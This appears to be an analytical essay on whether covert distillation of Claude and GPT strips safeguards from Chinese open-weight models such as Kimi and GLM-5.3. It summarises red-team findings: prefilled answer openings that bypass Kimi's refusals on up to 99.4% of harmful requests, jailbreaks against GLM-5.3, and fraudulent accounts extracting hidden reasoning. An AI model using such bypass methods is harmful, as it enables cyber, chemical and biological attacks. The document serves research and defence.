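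These claims need different evidence. "Retain" and "stripped out" suggest that the safeguards reached the student and then disappeared, but a student trained on coding answers may never have had them. The Frontier Model Forum's wording describes a failure to transfer, which is more plausible. Anthropic's October wording is about what companies chose to release, so it could be true even if distillation had no effect on refusals.

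Some safeguards can't transfer through distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI run classifiers on their own servers and ban accounts that break their rules. Training a student on a model's answers doesn't copy these safeguards, or the filters on Alpaca's demo and DeepSeek's service. A company that distilled Claude with Anthropic's consent would still have to build its own classifiers and enforce its own rules.

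A student model learns the same thing from a given answer whether or not its developer had permission to use it. However, covert access usually rules out on-policy distillation from the proprietary model, though the company training the student could still use that method with a teacher of its own.

### What capability data teach about refusing

The Frontier Model Forum's claim is plausible for a dataset chosen to improve coding. Suppose a company collects a million answers to programming tasks, and 1,000 of them are refusals because the task looked like malware. The company then runs the code in each answer and keeps only the answers that pass its tests. Refusals contain no code to run, so this step unintentionally removes all 1,000, and the student is trained on none of the teacher's refusals.

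Training on this set, like training on other harmless data, can also weaken any refusals the student already had. If the developer then trains the model for safety, that training may supply the refusals the distilled data lacked. DeepSeek did this with R1, whose last round of training included safety rewards.

Helen Toner leads a Georgetown University research center and served on OpenAI's board until 2023. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she argues that distillation can only be one part of a training pipeline. It can help a company speed up or skip some stages, but it can't copy a whole model. Her testimony concerns intellectual property, but the same point applies to safety, because every other stage can also change how often a model refuses.

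Grading could make a student more or less safe, depending on the rubric. The student writes the answers and Claude only scores them. If the rubric gives points only for working code, a student that refuses to write malware scores zero, so training makes that refusal less likely, even if Claude would have refused the same request. A rubric that penalized dangerous answers would have the opposite effect. Anthropic doesn't say what DeepSeek's rubrics rewarded.

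A company can also use a teacher to produce behavior the teacher doesn't normally show, as DeepSeek did when it had Claude write the censorship-safe rewrites. A small amount of such data may be enough to pass the behavior to a student, since thirty censored answers about Taiwan gave a Qwen model the habit of censorship in the experiment described earlier.

A company using a fraudulent account could also collect refusals, for example by sending Claude 5,000 harmful requests and saving its refusals. The imitation models of 2023 picked up some of ChatGPT's refusals because people had asked ChatGPT for things it declined to do. If covertly distilled models have learned little of their teachers' caution, the most likely reason is that their developers didn't prompt the teachers for examples of it.

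### What tests of Kimi and GLM found

Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) ran the newest test, on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and published it through the research organization FAR.AI as *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. They asked the model for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It complied with 0.3% of direct requests. When they wrote the opening of its answer themselves, using the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

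The 0.3% is hard to reconcile with the idea that distillation removes all protections. If the distilled data contained few refusals, Moonshot's own safety training is the most likely source of Kimi's refusals.

The 99.4% shows that those refusals depend heavily on how the answer begins. But this weakness is common in models with ordinary safety training, so distillation isn't needed to explain it. A company that hosts Kimi can stop customers from writing the start of the model's answers, but it can't stop someone who has downloaded the weights.

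Moonshot also removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. Moonshot said it didn't want to release open weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability. It also argued that open models help more organizations inspect and secure their own software.

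If removing data keeps a model from acquiring a skill, no prompt can retrieve that skill, whereas a few words can get an attacker past a refusal. It is unclear how well this worked for Kimi, because general coding skill is useful for hacking and the prefilled openings still produced harmful answers to cyber requests. A tester would have to check whether the resulting attacks work, as well as whether the model agrees to write them.

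Z.AI's GLM-5.3 seems to combine strong hacking ability with weak safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete cyber exploits without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never succeeded against "safeguarded" Claude models.

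Fasano and colleagues published this study through Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and has accused it of distillation, so another group should repeat the tests. They cite an assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had already described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The assessment supports the study's finding about capability but not the one about safeguards.

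The comparison with Claude is useful for estimating risk because Claude runs behind Anthropic's protections, while anyone can download the other model. It is less useful for explaining why the results differ. If "safeguarded" includes classifiers on Anthropic's servers, part of the gap comes from those classifiers rather than from how either model learned to refuse.

Kimi K3, an earlier model, was much worse at hacking than the leading US models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers joint tests by the British and American institutes, including one in which a model is given a known vulnerability and has to build a working exploit. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an overall score of 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading US models. These tests measured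 ability, not how often Kimi K3 refuses. If Moonshot did train it on Claude Fable 5's answers, as the US agencies say, that training evidently didn't make it as good at hacking as the leading US models.

To connect any of these weaknesses with distillation, a tester would need the checkpoint from just before the company added the disputed data. CNAS notes that outside analysts have neither the companies' baseline models nor the data. An easier check would be to run the same attacks on open-weight models whose developers used only permitted teachers. If prefilled openings worked about as often on those models as on Kimi, covert distillation would be a poor explanation for Kimi's result.

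Someone deciding whether to use one of these models can test the released weights without first settling the cause. They can try direct requests and prefilled openings, with and without the chat template, then repeat the tests with their own filters in place. An accusation of covert distillation is a good reason to test thoroughly, but it can't replace the results, as the 0.3% for direct requests to Kimi shows.

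### Hiding the traces

Anthropic and OpenAI have responded mainly by making their models' reasoning harder to extract. Both companies tested whether this matters by training student models on reasoning from their own models. In Anthropic's test, a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to Xu (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. OpenAI also found that students trained on exact traces did better on coding and defensive security tasks than students trained on summaries.

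The defenses appear to work. Anthropic says its new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

This can slow the spread of dangerous abilities, but it doesn't make a student more likely to refuse harmful requests. It could also remove some useful examples, since traces in which a model recognizes a danger and then declines help teach a reasoning model to refuse. That loss is probably small, because the accused companies don't seem to have been looking for such traces.

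Hiding the reasoning also has a drawback for ordinary customers. O'Shei argues that they need to see it to notice when an agent has stopped following instructions, and that without it a bad process can run longer before anyone intervenes.

Another defense, recommended by the US agencies, is to subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive. This could make the student less capable, but its effect on safety is harder to predict. Training on slightly wrong answers might also make the student less reliable in ways nobody intended, and customers wrongly suspected of distilling would get the altered answers too.

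### How much weight distillation can bear

In the Interconnects essay *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert rejects the term "distillation attacks". He thinks the real offense is getting around a service's access controls and tricking models into revealing hidden reasoning. He would call this jailbreaking or abuse, so that people don't blame distillation, a standard research method. Lambert has an interest in the outcome, since Ai2's models depend on distillation, but the distinction also matters for safety. Rules against fraudulent accounts can protect the teacher without restricting developers who distill with permission.

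Lambert also points out that it is hard to say what counts as a distilled model. A developer might use GPT's answers to train a small tool that converts PDFs to clean text, run the tool on a huge collection of documents, and then train a new model from scratch on the result. GPT contributed indirectly to the new model, but it is hard to see how GPT's refusals could have carried over through the converted text, or why anyone would blame GPT for the new model's behavior.

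Lambert fears that a broad crackdown could effectively ban Chinese open-weight models in the US. Western academics and small companies would lose models they rely on, and replacing them would take at least six months. The loss would also hurt safety research, since most of the experiments on distillation and refusals described so far used Qwen or DeepSeek models.

In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026), Sokhansanj accepts that strong measures could be justified if distillation poses a serious safety risk, but argues that nobody yet knows whether it does. He notes that DeepSeek is among China's strongest developers despite having had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax. He wants CAISI to study whether distillation materially improves dangerous abilities, whether it "transfers or strips away safeguards", and whether existing open-weight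 models already offer attackers the same help.

One of his premises has since become doubtful. He wrote in July that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining full hidden reasoning, but OpenAI's September announcement describes a campaign that got models to reproduce protected reasoning in visible form.

Toner took a position between the skeptics and the companies. She told senators there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but that public information didn't show how much it helped them. She considered several other factors at least as important, including the ability of Chinese scientists and engineers. She also warned that companies mustn't use fears about intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks, such as safety test results.

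CNAS thinks the evidence is already strong enough to act on. It argues that companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't invest so much in distillation if it didn't work. That is a fair reason to think distillation helps, but it doesn't show how much. CNAS acknowledges that another pattern, in which Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and coding than on abstract puzzles, would also appear if the companies had simply put more effort into science and coding.

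This disagreement is mostly about capability, where Anthropic's argument is strongest. Distillation can be dangerous even if it doesn't weaken the model's refusals, because it can give a powerful ability to a company that protects it poorly, sooner than the company could have developed it alone. GLM-5.3 may be such a case, but showing that would require knowing how good it would have been at hacking without the disputed data.

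### The comparison that would settle it

CNAS describes the right experiment for measuring capability, which is to train the same baseline model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without it. To measure the effect on safety, the second copy should be trained on replacement data, as in the control proposed for R1's students. A teacher the developer is allowed to use could generate this data by answering the same prompts. Both copies should then go through the same safety training and be tested before and after it.

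The table gives invented results for two such experiments. Each figure is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

| | Disputed data | Replacement data |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, before safety training | 64% | 62% |
| Experiment 1, after safety training | 30% | 29% |
| Experiment 2, before safety training | 64% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, after safety training | 30% | 9% |

The finished model has the same 30% rate in both experiments, so testing the released weights couldn't distinguish them. In the first, the replacement data lead to almost the same result, which means the developer's safety training was too weak. In the second, the disputed data make the same safety training much less effective, so distillation would be to blame.

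The experiment should also measure whether the harmful answers work. Suppose that in the first experiment the disputed data raise the share of hacking tasks the model can solve from 20% to 40%. If willingness and ability are independent, the share of malicious requests that end in a working attack is $0.29 \times 0.20 \approx 6\%$ with the replacement data and $0.30 \times 0.40 = 12\%$ with the disputed data. Distillation would have roughly doubled the rate of working attacks while leaving the refusal rate almost unchanged.

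CNAS estimates that isolating distillation's contribution at full scale would take training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars. The accused companies could do this most easily because they have the baseline models and the data, but they have little reason to. Anthropic and OpenAI could run a smaller version, since they have already trained students on their own models' traces to measure capability. They could give those students and their starting models the same harmful prompts, add a control trained on another teacher's traces, and publish the results. This would directly test the claim that safeguards are lost in distillation, though the results might not predict what happens in a model the size of Kimi K3.
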